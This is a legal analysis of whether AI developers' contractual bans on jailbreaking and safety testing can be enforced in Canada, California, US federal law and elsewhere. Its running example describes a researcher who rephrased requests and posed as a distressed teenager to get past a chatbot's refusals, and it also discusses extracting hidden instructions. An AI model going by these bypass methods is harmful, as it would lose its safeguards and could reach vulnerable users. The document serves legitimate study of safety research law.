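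Australia's unfair terms law covers small businesses with fewer than 100 employees or an annual turnover below A$10 million. A small firm that audits chatbots for schools would therefore have a claim in Australia that it would lack in Ontario, but a university would generally be too large to qualify.

The laboratory could still rely on Australia's separate ban on unconscionable conduct in business, which applies whatever the customer's size. In *ACCC v Quantum Housing* (2021), the Full Federal Court held that this ban, unlike Australia's judge-made doctrine of unconscionability, does not require the victim to have a special disadvantage. Judges consider the parties' relative strength, whether the company imposed conditions it did not need, and how it behaved after making the contract. A developer that enforced its policy only against critics would be at some risk, but one that warned the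 laboratory and gave it a chance to stop, as in the example, would be fairly safe.

### How the regimes compare

| | Can it void a ban on testing? | Can it void a ban on publishing? | Can a regulator act before a user sues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, 2002 Act | Possibly, usually by cancelling the whole contract | Only under the same general rules | Yes |
| Ontario, 2023 Act, once in force | Possibly, and harsh terms can be enough | Yes, for reviews and complaints to the ministry | Yes, with penalties |
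| British Columbia | Possibly, and the company bears the burden of proof | Yes, for reviews | Yes, with penalties |
| Quebec | Only if the ban is abusive | Only if the ban is abusive | Yes, for terms the consumer statute specifically prohibits |
| EU and UK | Probably not for a chatbot, but often for software that the user has a copy of | Probably | Yes, and consumer groups can sue too |
| Australia | Possibly, unless the company proves that it needs the ban | Probably | Yes, with very large penalties |

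The last column may matter most to someone like the student, whose claim is worth less than an hour of a lawyer's time. Consumer Protection BC's *Our laws* confirms that the agency is responsible for enforcing the province's Act, and anyone can send it a complaint. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to find that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. A regulator can also demand internal records that an individual researcher would struggle to obtain.

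But regulators tend to pursue practices that cost many people money, and a ban on jailbreaking affects few subscribers directly. No regulator in these countries appears to have challenged a developer over a ban on safety testing. A regulator would probably be more interested in a complaint about Anthropic's indemnity, which binds every Canadian who uses Claude.

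## What would California and US federal law say?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts choose California law, but a developer may gain less than it expects by holding the student in Toronto to that choice. A standard form contract counts against its drafter more readily in California than under *Heller*, and both California and the US Congress have passed laws against contracts that silence customers. These laws help researchers much more with publishing a report than with jailbreaking a chatbot to gather the findings.

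### Unconscionability in California

Under *Section 1670.5* of California's Civil Code, a judge may find that a contract or "any clause of the contract" was unconscionable when the parties made it. The judge can refuse to enforce the contract, enforce it without the clause, or limit how the clause applies. A researcher can therefore challenge one restriction and keep the rest of the contract, a point covered only in a footnote in *Heller*. The judge must give both sides a chance to present evidence of the clause's commercial setting, purpose and effect.

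California courts require a claimant to show both procedural and substantive unconscionability. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties made the contract. It can come from oppression, where the weaker party has no real chance to negotiate, or from surprise, where the terms are hidden or hard to understand. Substantive unconscionability means that the terms themselves are overly harsh or one-sided. The more a claimant shows of one, the less they need to show of the other.

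The leading authority for this sliding scale is the California Supreme Court's *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc.* (2000). An employer required its employees to arbitrate their claims against it but did not agree to arbitrate its own claims against them. The court held that such an arrangement lacks basic fairness unless the employer can justify it by "business realities". After the employees had left, the employer offered to apply the clause to both sides. This did not save the clause, just as Uber's late offer to hold Heller's arbitration in Ontario did not save Uber's.

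The California Supreme Court applied the scale again in February 2026, in *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc.* Evangelina Fuentes, a job applicant at a car dealership, had five minutes to complete a packet of forms. One form contained an arbitration clause of about 900 words, in blurry type squeezed into about three inches of the page. The dealership later dismissed her after she asked to extend her medical leave for cancer treatment.

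The court held that tiny print makes the process unfair but not the terms themselves. Because the process was so unfair, however, even slightly unfair terms could be enough to defeat the clause. The court sent the case back for further proceedings, and Chief Justice Guerrero dissented, according to *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc*, the law firm GMSR's account of the ruling.

*Sliding Scales of Justice*, in the *California Law Review*, defends the sliding scale as a flexible way to handle form contracts and long-term, unequal relationships such as employment. It also considers whether one kind of unfairness, if severe enough, should suffice on its own. For now, a claimant must prove both kinds.

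### How the same clauses would fare

In California, unlike under *Heller*, every contract of adhesion involves some procedural unconscionability, so the student would pass the first step just by showing that the developer's terms were not negotiable. An expert who had read the usage policy could do the same, because understanding a term reduces surprise but doesn't make it negotiable.

However, the California Supreme Court said in *Ramirez v. Charter Communications* that adhesion alone generally shows "only a low degree" of procedural unconscionability (quoted in At the Lectern's *Arbitration agreement might be enforceable after unconscionable terms are severed*, 2024). The student had plenty of time to read the terms and was under no pressure to subscribe, so they would need to show that a clause is seriously unfair.

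| Clause | Likely result under *Heller* | Likely result in California |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on jailbreaking | Stands | Stands |
| Ban on causing reputational harm, if it covers criticism | Vulnerable | Void under separate laws on customers' speech |
| Anthropic's indemnity | Most vulnerable | Vulnerable, because only the user has to give one |
| Anthropic's advance agreement to an injunction | Vulnerable | Most vulnerable |
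| OpenAI's arbitration clause | Stands unless the fees are high | Probably stands |

The developer could defend the ban on jailbreaking with the same "business realities" that it would cite in Canada, such as the difficulty of telling researchers from criminals. The court in *Fuentes* repeated that unconscionability is not concerned with "a simple old-fashioned bad bargain", and an ordinary subscriber's promise not to bypass the safeguards is hardly a bad bargain.

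Anthropic's injunction clause is more vulnerable because California judges have considered similar ones. In *Carbajal v. CWPSC* (2016), an appeal court refused to enforce a painting company's arbitration agreement with an intern, partly because the company could seek an injunction in court without posting a bond while she had to arbitrate. Anthropic's users also give up the bond and any right to oppose the injunction. *Carbajal* was an employment case, and courts are particularly alert to pressure on workers, but Anthropic's clause is one-sided in the same way.

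OpenAI's best defence of its arbitration clause is that users can opt out. In *Mohamed v. Uber* (2016), a federal appeal court upheld a term requiring an arbitrator to decide drivers' challenges to their arbitration agreement, because the drivers could have opted out of arbitration within 30 days. The California Supreme Court was more sceptical in *Gentry v. Superior Court* (2007), finding some procedural unfairness despite a similar opt-out. A user could also argue that OpenAI's exception for injunctions against "unauthorized use or abuse" is open to both sides but in practice useful only to OpenAI. That is a fair criticism under *Armendariz*, but the exception for small claims courts partly offsets the imbalance.

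California law would also be more favourable to the university laboratory. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company bought a machine for sorting tomatoes and lost much of its crop when the machine could not keep up. An appeal court held that the manufacturer could not rely on standard terms disclaiming its warranties and excluding liability for the lost crop, even though the buyer was a business. The laboratory would still have to explain why its legal office never tried to negotiate. American courts also sometimes consider monopoly power, as the *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Heller* noted. That might help a laboratory that needs to test a particular company's chatbot.

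California law also gives researchers a stronger basis for raising the danger to strangers, which *Heller* largely leaves out. In *Fuentes*, the California Supreme Court repeated that suspect terms include those that "contravene the public interest or public policy", and a researcher could argue that a term hiding dangerous flaws is one of them. That support is limited, because the court used the phrase in a general description of unfair terms, and these cases were disputes between employers and their workers. A judge would still want to see how the ban was unfair to the person who accepted it.

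### Injunctions that protect the public

Sharon McGill paid Citibank a monthly premium for a plan meant to defer or credit amounts on her credit card if she lost her job. After losing her job, she sued over how Citibank marketed the plan and handled her claim, and asked for an order to stop the bank from misleading other people. Citibank's arbitration clause allowed relief only for the individual customer, and both sides agreed that it prevented her from seeking such an order in arbitration or in court.

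In *McGill v. Citibank, N.A.* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that Citibank could not enforce its arbitration clause to the extent that it waived a customer's right to seek a public injunction in any forum. A public injunction is an order whose primary purpose and effect is to stop unlawful acts that threaten to injure the general public. Disputing's *California Supreme Court invalidates Citibank arbitration provision* quotes the Civil Code provision behind the decision: "a law established for a public reason cannot be contravened by a private agreement." The law firm Seyfarth explains that this rule applies to every kind of contract. The court therefore saw no conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires judges to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts.

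*McGill* addresses part of the problem of the teenager in Halifax, because the purpose of a public injunction is to protect strangers. The student would still have to prove that the developer was acting unlawfully. One route is California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which prohibits putting an unconscionable provision in a consumer contract. If a judge found Anthropic's indemnity unconscionable, the student could ask for an order removing it from future contracts. The same claim would fail against the ban on jailbreaking if that ban was lawful.

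The claimant must also have lost money or property, a condition that California's voters set in 2004 for private lawsuits under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. *California Supreme Court finds waiver of statutory remedies unenforceable* (2017) points out that someone who meets this condition can seek every form of relief the law allows, including an injunction. The student lost the rest of a month's fee, which might be enough. A researcher who used a free account would have more difficulty meeting this condition.

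Courts disagree about who counts as the public. In *Hodges v. Comcast* (2021), a federal appeal court held that an order benefiting only a company's cable subscribers was not a public injunction. In *Maldonado v. Fast Auto Loans*, decided the same year, a California appeal court held that an order stopping a lender from charging unconscionable interest was a public injunction, because it would protect anyone who might borrow in future. A chatbot company would argue from *Hodges* that changing its terms directly benefits only people who accept them. The student would reply that almost anyone might become a user.

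OpenAI has drafted its terms with *McGill* in mind. Users can receive "only individual relief" in arbitration, but they may ask a court for a public injunction after arbitrating everything else. A student would therefore have to negotiate informally for up to 60 days, then arbitrate a claim worth a few dollars, before asking a judge for a public injunction. If the arbitrator rejected the student's claim, OpenAI could argue that the student had no loss and so no right to continue. This sequence preserves the right that *McGill* protects but makes users much less likely to exercise it. Anthropic has no arbitration clause, so its users could ask a San Francisco court for a public injunction immediately.

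### California's law against silencing customers

Since January 2015, § 1670.8 of the California Civil Code has barred contracts for the sale or lease of consumer goods or services from waiving the consumer's right to make "any statement" about the seller, its employees or what it sells. This wording is broader than that of British Columbia's similar law, which protects only reviews, so it avoids any argument about whether a technical report on a chatbot counts as a review.

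Companies may not threaten to enforce such a clause or "otherwise penalize" a consumer for a protected statement. The penalty is up to $2,500 for a first violation and up to $5,000 for each later one, plus up to $10,000 more if the violation is wilful, intentional or reckless. The consumer can sue and keep the penalty, which makes the claim far more worthwhile than one for part of a monthly subscription.

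The ban on penalties is the student's best argument about the closed account. A judge might infer from the timing that the developer was punishing the student for speaking. The developer would answer that it closed the account for jailbreaking, which it learned about from the report. Both explanations are plausible, and the outcome would probably depend on internal messages and on how the developer treated users who jailbroke its chatbot but published nothing.

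Courts have given little guidance on the section. Latham & Watkins' *Website Terms of Use May Risk Liability Under California Law* described it as "seldom litigated" before customers began a series of proposed class actions over retailers' website terms. Those cases concerned clauses against disparagement, which OpenAI's consumer terms do not contain. Anthropic's clause on reputational harm is the closest match, but the section could apply to it only if a court read the clause as covering what users say outside Claude.

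### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

A similar federal law, the *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*, has more detailed definitions. It voids any provision of a form contract that prohibits or restricts a "covered communication", imposes a penalty or fee for making one, or takes more than a non-exclusive licence to the customer's intellectual property rights in it. The Act also makes it unlawful to offer a contract with such a provision.

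A covered communication is a written, spoken or pictorial review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of a company's goods, services or conduct. Its author must be an individual who is a party to the form contract. A form contract has standardized terms that the company uses in selling or leasing something and that the individual had no meaningful opportunity to negotiate.

The student's report easily meets this definition. It assesses how a chatbot performed on 200 messages, and the student bought a subscription on terms nobody could negotiate. The word "assessment" suits a systematic test better than "review" does. The definition does not exclude experts, or findings that embarrass the company.

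The laboratory falls outside the Consumer Review Fairness Act because the party to the contract is the university, which is not an individual, and the scientists who wrote the paper are not parties. ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms* likewise concluded that contracts between businesses are probably outside the Act. A scientist who repeated part of the study on a personal subscription would have a much better claim to protection. Someone with a free account might not, since it is doubtful that the developer is "selling" them anything.

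The Act also has exceptions that matter to safety researchers:

- It does not affect duties of confidentiality imposed by law, or lawsuits for defamation.
- A contract may forbid the disclosure of trade secrets, or of confidential commercial information obtained from someone. This could cover a developer's private emails about an unfixed flaw, and perhaps hidden instructions that a tester extracts from a chatbot.
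- A contract may forbid content that is unlawful or "clearly false or misleading".
- A contract may forbid content containing viruses or other "potentially damaging computer code, processes, programs, applications, or files".
- Employment and independent contractor agreements do not count as form contracts. A paid red teamer therefore probably cannot use the Act to escape a non-disclosure agreement.

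A developer could argue that a working jailbreak prompt is a potentially damaging "process". The argument is weak, because Congress listed the word alongside viruses and worms, and a prompt is ordinary text. But a judge might be inclined to accept it if the prompt reliably produced instructions for a weapon. The student avoided the problem by leaving out the prompt's exact wording.

### Is the testing behind a review protected?

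The federal Act protects communications, and a jailbreak is not a communication in the relevant sense. The student could reply that the Act voids terms that restrict a person's "ability" to communicate an assessment, and that nobody can communicate an assessment they were forbidden to carry out. On this reading, Mistral's ban on "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" would be an indirect ban on publishing the results.

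Another part of the Act gives this argument some support. Congress expressly preserved a company's right to set conditions on photographing or filming its property, but only when an employee or contractor of a commercial entity does so for commercial purposes. That exception would be unnecessary if the Act never affected how people gather material for a review. A hotel, for instance, probably cannot get around the Act by forbidding guests to photograph mould in the bathroom.

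Still, the argument should not protect every method of investigation. The same guest could not break into the hotel's kitchen to review its hygiene. A judge could reasonably distinguish ordinary use of a service from defeating one of its controls. Under that distinction, the student's plain requests for help were ordinary use, but the rephrased requests probably were not, even though both went into the same box, because the student wrote them to get past a refusal.

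The Act gives individuals no right to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces it together with state officials. If a company tries to rely on a void clause, a user could still point out that it is void. The FTC brought its first cases based solely on the Act against a heating and electrical contractor, a flooring seller and a horseback riding company. These cases show that the agency will act against clauses that plainly forbid criticism, but they give little idea of how it would treat a ban on testing.

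### The antivirus company that banned reviews

Before either law existed, New York's attorney general challenged a clause that restricted criticism and test results. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, printed three "rules and regulations" on its discs and download page. Customers could not rent or lend the product, disclose the result of any benchmark test (a standard test for comparing products) without written approval, or publish a review without consent.

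In 1999 the online magazine *Network World Fusion* compared six firewall programs, including Network Associates' Gauntlet, although the company had apparently refused permission. When Gauntlet did badly, the company complained to the magazine and quoted the clause. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and then sued. According to Pinsent Masons' *New York sues for right to criticise McAfee software*, he called it "unconscionable" for a reputable developer to try to censor public debate about its products.

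In January 2003, the judge ruled for Spitzer under New York's laws against deceptive and fraudulent business practices, not on the ground of unconscionability. The decision, *People v. Network Associates, Inc*, came from the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. The licence in the box stated that it was the entire agreement, and it contained no ban on reviews. Customers who read both the licence and the clause might therefore conclude that the "rules and regulations" came from some law or outside authority. The clause was deceptive because it could make people think that publishing a review was illegal.

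Network Associates objected that nobody had shown that the clause misled or deterred any customer, but the judge replied that the capacity to deceive was enough. A regulator using a law like New York's against an AI developer would therefore not need to measure how much research the developer's terms prevent. Network Associates also argued, unsuccessfully, that it had never enforced the clause and had stopped using it. The judge noted that some newer products still carried similar language.

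The judge prohibited the company from selling software with the clause. She also ordered it to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting the publication of tests or reviews again, and to certify how many copies it had sold with the clause. Spitzer wanted a penalty of 50 cents for each copy, but the judge put off deciding on any penalty until she knew the number.

FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) called the decision "novel" and a warning to software vendors. But the decision is a limited precedent, because a company could avoid the judge's reasoning by putting the same ban in the licence and describing it honestly as a contract term. Anthropic's ban on unauthorized jailbreaking is already that clear.

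Anthropic's waiver of claims under the laws of other jurisdictions is more open to challenge, because it could mislead Canadians about their rights under provincial law. That is closer to the deception in *Network Associates* than any of the bans on testing are.

### Benchmark bans in database licences

Network Associates told the court that bans on publishing benchmark results were common in the industry, and it produced other companies' licences as evidence. Bradner (2003), in *Discussing crap*, likewise wrote that other companies had such terms, but that Network Associates was the first to be sued over them.

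The best-known bans on publishing test results are in database licences. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped publish benchmarks in which Oracle's database performed poorly. Oracle then began forbidding customers to disclose benchmark results without its consent. Other database companies copied the term, which people in the industry still call a DeWitt clause. Microsoft's SQL Server licences, for example, have required customers to get written approval before disclosing benchmark results.

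No court appears to have decided whether a company can enforce a DeWitt clause against a customer who publishes accurate results. The judge in *Network Associates* didn't settle the question, because she objected to how the company had presented its ban. The federal Act on reviews probably does not help most database customers, because they are businesses. The clauses have therefore survived for decades, and researchers have often responded by hiding the names of the products they tested.

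Public criticism has sometimes worked faster than litigation. In 2018 Intel released a fix for a security flaw in its processors under a licence that banned publishing benchmarks. Customers who wanted to know how much the fix would slow their computers complained, and Intel withdrew the ban within days. An AI developer that used its terms to suppress a safety report might face similar pressure, although a student would find it harder to attract attention than Intel's customers did.

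### Recent cases against AI developers

No US court or regulator appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether an AI developer's ban on testing is unconscionable or whether its terms unlawfully restrict criticism. Users have sued over other matters, and the early disputes have concerned arbitration.

In January 2026, ChatGPT subscribers were arguing that Microsoft had no right to send their antitrust claims to arbitration, as Koenig (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Users Say Microsoft Can't Duck Antitrust Suit*. That May, another user filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* (2026) identified OpenAI's arbitration agreement and class action waiver as an obvious issue in the case. A ruling on those terms could show how a judge views the way users accept OpenAI's contract,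 but it would not decide whether users may test the product.

California has also narrowed what companies can send to arbitration. Since January 2026, *§ 1670.15* of the California Civil Code (2025) has limited the dispute terms in a consumer contract to disputes over the "use, payment, or provision" of what that contract supplies. The student's complaint about a closed account falls within those words, so the new rule would not keep it out of arbitration. A developer would have more trouble arbitrating a claim about the published report, such as defamation, because a report on the student's own website is not a use of the chatbot.

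## What would a researcher gain if the term were struck down?

If the student in Toronto persuaded a judge that the ban on jailbreaking was unconscionable, the developer could no longer enforce it against the student in court. But the developer might be free to keep the student's account closed, and other laws might still forbid some kinds of testing.

### What happens to the rest of the contract

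A judge who finds one term unconscionable can usually sever it, which removes that term and leaves the rest of the contract in force. The student needs severance because cancelling the whole contract would also end the right to use the chatbot.

Under Anthropic's consumer terms, an invalid term, or invalid part of a term, does not affect the rest. Under OpenAI's terms, an unenforceable provision still applies "to the maximum extent permissible". OpenAI's wording gives a judge a reason to narrow an unfair ban instead of deleting it, for example by exempting good-faith research but otherwise keeping the ban.

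Canadian courts are reluctant to narrow an overbroad term so that they can enforce it. In *Shafron v KRG Insurance Brokers* (2009), an insurance broker had promised not to compete in the "Metropolitan City of Vancouver", a place with no legal definition. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to rewrite the promise. It reasoned that if judges routinely repaired such terms, employers could demand far too much without risk. The court had been more flexible in *New Solutions* (2004), where it reduced an illegal interest rate to the maximum set by statute. A court narrowing an AI developer's terms would have no statute to tell it where careful safety testing ends and other jailbreaking begins.

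A judge who followed *Shafron* might therefore have to strike out the whole ban or leave it alone. This could hurt the student, because a judge who did not want to free every jailbreaker from the ban might be less willing to call it unconscionable.

The same problem arose in *Heller*, where the judges debated whether to sever part of Uber's arbitration agreement or strike it all down (Kwan, *Unconscionable Arbitration Agreement*). Justice Côté relied partly on American law, which Kwan thinks she oversimplified.

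The student would also have to challenge more than one clause. Anthropic bans jailbreaking in its usage policy, but its consumer terms also forbid bypassing "protective measures", and the rule against soliciting methods of self-harm could cover some of the same messages. If the student defeated only the jailbreaking clause, a developer with similar terms could still rely on the others.

Even after a complete victory, the developer could publish a narrower ban the next day. Anthropic treats anyone who keeps using the service as having accepted its new terms. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes that materially disadvantage users, but those who object have to stop using the service. A narrower ban might be an improvement for researchers, but the student would have to start again to challenge it.

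### Why winning does not restore the account

Unconscionability works mainly as a defence. If the developer sued the student for breaching the ban, or demanded money under the indemnity because of that breach, the student could answer that the ban was unenforceable. But nobody has sued the student, who therefore needs a way to start a case against the developer.

The student could ask for a declaration, a formal ruling on the parties' rights. Under *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the dispute must be real and not theoretical, and the person asking must have a genuine interest in it. The developer might argue that closing the account made the dispute theoretical. The student could reply that the developer gave the disputed term as its reason for closing the account.

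A declaration does not order anyone to do anything. To get money, the student would have to show that the developer broke the contract by closing the account without a valid reason. The damages would probably be the unused part of a month's fee, perhaps with some compensation for the lost conversations. The contract also caps the developer's liability.

To get the account back, the student would need an order forcing the developer to perform the contract. Canadian courts generally make such orders only when money is an inadequate remedy. The student has a decent argument that it is inadequate here, because money would not let the student check whether the chatbot still gives the dangerous advice. But judges are reluctant to supervise a continuing relationship between parties who have fallen out. To get the account back before trial, the student would need to show a strong initial case under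 *R v Canadian Broadcasting Corp* (2018), which is hard on a question no Canadian court appears to have decided.

Private companies can usually choose their customers. Section 75 of Canada's Competition Act is an exception that might help a professional auditor. It lets the Competition Tribunal order a company to supply a customer whose business suffers because it cannot get a product on usual trade terms. A small firm that audits chatbots for schools could try this, but it would have to be willing to meet the usual terms, including the research ban. A danger to the public would not by itself satisfy the section.

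### Which closure powers would remain?

The value of defeating the ban depends heavily on what else the contract allows.

Anthropic would lose very little, because it can end a researcher's access without a breach. If it believes a user has breached the terms, it can close the account without a refund. It can also end a subscription "at any time for any other reason", but must then refund the unused part of the fee to people who subscribed through its website. Refunds for app store subscribers depend on the store's rules. A separate clause lets Anthropic suspend or discontinue access for anyone, including free users, without notice.

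Suppose a subscriber pays $20 for 30 days and Anthropic closes the account with 18 days left. If the ban is valid, the subscriber gets nothing back. If the ban is void and Anthropic instead uses its general power to close accounts, the subscriber gets $12 back, but the testing still stops.

OpenAI can end one person's subscription only if it determines that the user breached the terms, that the law requires the closure, or that their use "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. It can also close unpaid accounts after a year without activity, and it can discontinue a whole service with notice and a refund.

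A subscriber who defeated OpenAI's ban would therefore have a better chance of keeping the account. OpenAI would probably rely instead on the risk of harm. It could point out that a user in the student's position had obtained methods of self-harm, and that the same wording might work for someone in danger. The user would reply that reporting the flaw reduces that danger. The words "could cause" favour OpenAI because they require only a possibility of harm.

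The university laboratory would have more trouble than the student proving unconscionability, but it might gain more from defeating the ban on some other ground, such as public policy. OpenAI's older business contract allows suspension mainly for a credible risk of harm or repeated or material policy violations. Without the ban, a developer using that contract would have to show that the laboratory's tests created a credible risk.

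### Does the duty of good faith limit those powers?

Since 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada has developed duties of good faith that apply even when a contract appears to give one side full discretion. The student would not have to prove unequal bargaining power, and a company cannot simply exclude these duties in its terms.

In *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014), Harish Bhasin sold education savings plans in Alberta for Can-Am. A rival dealer wanted to take over his business. Can-Am misled Bhasin about its plans and about the rival's role in auditing him, then exercised its right not to renew his contract. The court held that parties must not lie to or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing the contract, and Bhasin recovered C$87,000.

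In *C.M. Callow v Zollinger* (2020), a group of condominium corporations in Ottawa could end a winter maintenance contract on 10 days' notice. Their managers decided in the spring to end it but let the contractor believe a renewal was likely. He did extra work for free over the summer, and they did not tell him about the decision until September. The court held that the corporations had used their termination right dishonestly. They had no general duty to reveal their plans, but they could not mislead him through half-truths or by letting him rely on a false impression they had created.

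These two cases would help the student if the developer lied about why it closed the account, for example by blaming a routine security review when a manager had ordered the closure because of the report. The student would still have trouble proving a loss, because an honest explanation would not have saved the account. Callow, by contrast, could have looked for other winter work if he had known the truth. A developer could also avoid such a claim by giving no reason.

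The student's better argument comes from *Wastech Services v Greater Vancouver Sewerage and Drainage District* (2021). Wastech hauled the Vancouver region's waste under a 20-year contract that let the district decide how much went to each disposal site. In 2011 the district sent more waste to a nearer site, and Wastech missed its target profit. The court held that a party must use a contractual discretion reasonably, meaning in a way connected to the purposes for which the contract granted it. Regardless of whether the decision was fair to Wastech, the company lost because the district had wanted to run the system efficiently, which was the purpose of the discretion.

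A developer's power to close accounts for breach or risk exists to prevent misuse and protect people. Closing an account to punish a truthful safety report is unconnected to that purpose, and could even defeat it by leaving a danger in place. Under *Wastech*, such a closure could well breach the contract. This is probably the student's strongest argument against the closure itself, since *Heller* concerns only the original bargain.

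The student would have difficulty proving that the developer closed the account as punishment. As under California's law against silencing customers, the developer would say it did so because of the jailbreaks, and the student would need the developer's internal records to show otherwise. *Wastech* also does not clearly settle how to treat a company that had both a proper reason and an improper one.

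Anthropic's power to end a subscription for any other reason is harder to challenge. Its purpose may simply be to let the company stop dealing with someone in exchange for a refund. Some case law does weigh against unlimited powers of this kind. In *Mohamed v Information Systems Architects* (2018), Ontario's Court of Appeal held that a company had not acted in good faith when it used a broadly worded termination clause to remove a consultant over an old criminal conviction, which he had disclosed before the contract began. But the consultant had lost months of paid work, and a judge might see less to protect in a consumer subscription with a refund.

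Even if the student won, the damages could be tiny. Under *Hamilton v Open Window Bakery* (2004), a court bases damages on what the claimant would have received if the other side had performed the contract in the way least costly to itself. If the developer could lawfully have ended the subscription with a partial refund, the student may recover no more than that refund.

The student would also have to keep the case under Canadian law. California law also implies a duty of good faith in contracts, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Carma Developers v Marathon* (1992) that the duty does not prohibit what a contract expressly permits. Anthropic's broad termination clause would be much harder to challenge under that rule.

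### Would the testing still be a crime in Canada?

Striking out a contractual ban does not change the criminal law. Section 342.1 of Canada's Criminal Code makes it an offence to obtain a computer service "fraudulently and without colour of right", with a maximum sentence of 10 years. The section also covers using a computer system to commit mischief to data, such as destroying data or blocking other people's use of it.

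Colour of right is a defence based on an honest belief in facts or private rights that, if correct, would make the conduct lawful. A student who sincerely believed the ban was unenforceable could rely on it even if a court later disagreed. A ruling against the ban would make that belief much easier to prove.

The student is unlikely to need the defence, because a subscriber who types an unusual message into an open account is using a service they have paid for. Pretending to be a distressed fifteen-year-old may deceive the chatbot, but the student did not use that pretence to obtain the service.

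The prosecution of David Livingston, a former chief of staff to Ontario's premier, involved a much more serious kind of deception. He misled a senior official to get special administrator access to government computers, which an outsider then used to wipe hard drives. In 2018 a judge convicted him of unauthorised use of a computer and attempted mischief to data. His position gave him some access to the system but did not authorise what he did. A ruling about jailbreaking would likewise not help a researcher who broke into a developer's servers or used an employee's password.

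If a court voids the ban, the student's access is mostly authorised while the account is open, because the developer has given the student permission to use the service and the court has removed a condition on that permission. Once the developer closes the account, the permission ends, and the ruling does not renew it. Opening another account under a false name would then be risky, because the student would be using deception to obtain a service the developer had refused to provide.

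### Canada's ban on bypassing technological protection measures

Canada's Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, whether or not a contract also prohibits it.

Like the Act's rule on copying software, its exception for security testing requires the consent of whoever runs the system. A ruling that the developer cannot enforce its ban would not supply that consent. Another exception, for encryption research, fits the study of a locked file better than the study of a chatbot's advice. It applies only if the researcher lawfully obtained the protected work, could not practically do the research without bypassing the measure protecting it, and informed the copyright owner.

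The student would instead argue that the Act does not apply. A chatbot's safeguards restrict the answers it gives to a user who already has access. They do not obviously control access to a copyrighted work, because the user never receives the model and a newly generated answer may not be copyrighted.

A developer would cite *Nintendo v King* (2017), where the Federal Court read the prohibition broadly. It held that even the physical shape of Nintendo's game cards could count as a protection measure, and awarded the company more than C$12 million against a seller of devices that let people play copied games. But that case involved access to games that were clearly copyrighted. In a 2024 dispute between the news site Blacklock's Reporter and the federal government, the same court held that using a properly obtained password did not bypass a paywall, and the student also used a valid account.

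If a court did apply the prohibition, the student's motive would affect the penalty. The criminal offence requires a commercial purpose. A copyright owner also cannot claim the Act's preset damages from an individual who bypassed a measure only for private purposes, though a judge might not count research for publication as a private purpose.

### US computer crime law

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. *Van Buren v United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, though he was allowed to use it only for police work. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because exceeding access means entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not using permitted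 access for a bad reason.

By that reasoning, the student's jailbreaks are probably not computer crime in the United States even if the contractual ban stands, because the student stayed within an ordinary chat window. But the court left open whether a contract, and not only a technical barrier, can make part of a computer off limits. Striking out the ban would matter more if a contract can.

Account closure again changes the researcher's legal position. In *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeal court that covers California held that breaching a website's terms was not enough for liability, but that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after a clear written demand to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after such a demand takes a real risk, even if a court has struck down the ban on jailbreaking.

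Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the policy's definition covers only work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", so they extended it to include other unwanted behaviour by AI systems. A prosecutor could doubt whether an AI system's bad advice to a teenager is a security flaw. The policy also does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

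### The exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing protection measures. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and others asked to widen it to cover research on AI trustworthiness, including discrimination and harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research.

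The Register recommended refusing the exemption, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She considered the research valuable and probably not an infringement of copyright. But she concluded that companies' control of their own services held it back, and that an exemption would not affect that control. A company could still close the account of a researcher who had complete immunity under section 1201.

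She also doubted that the section applied to the methods researchers had described:

- **New accounts.** Most trial courts had held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the person lacks permission.
- **Rate limits.** These limit how fast someone can send messages. Researchers who slow their scripts down are complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
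- **Safeguards.** Filters, hidden instructions and safety training do not require a password or similar step to gain access, and a nearly unlimited variety of prompts gets through them. The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt.

In her view, the consequences of jailbreaking come from "the platform's interpretation of its terms of service". This makes contract law more important to researchers, because the contract restricts them where section 1201 probably does not.

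The evidence of harm was thin. One team had limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension, but nothing suggested that section 1201 had deterred the team. Reid Southen had finished his Midjourney project despite the bans. The Register also worried that an unnecessary exemption would imply that similar research outside it was illegal.

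The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed in part. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions could be circumvention, because the developer had trained the model not to reveal them. That is plausible, since somebody wrote those instructions and they may be copyrighted. The agency's view does not affect the student, who was testing advice and did not try to extract anything.

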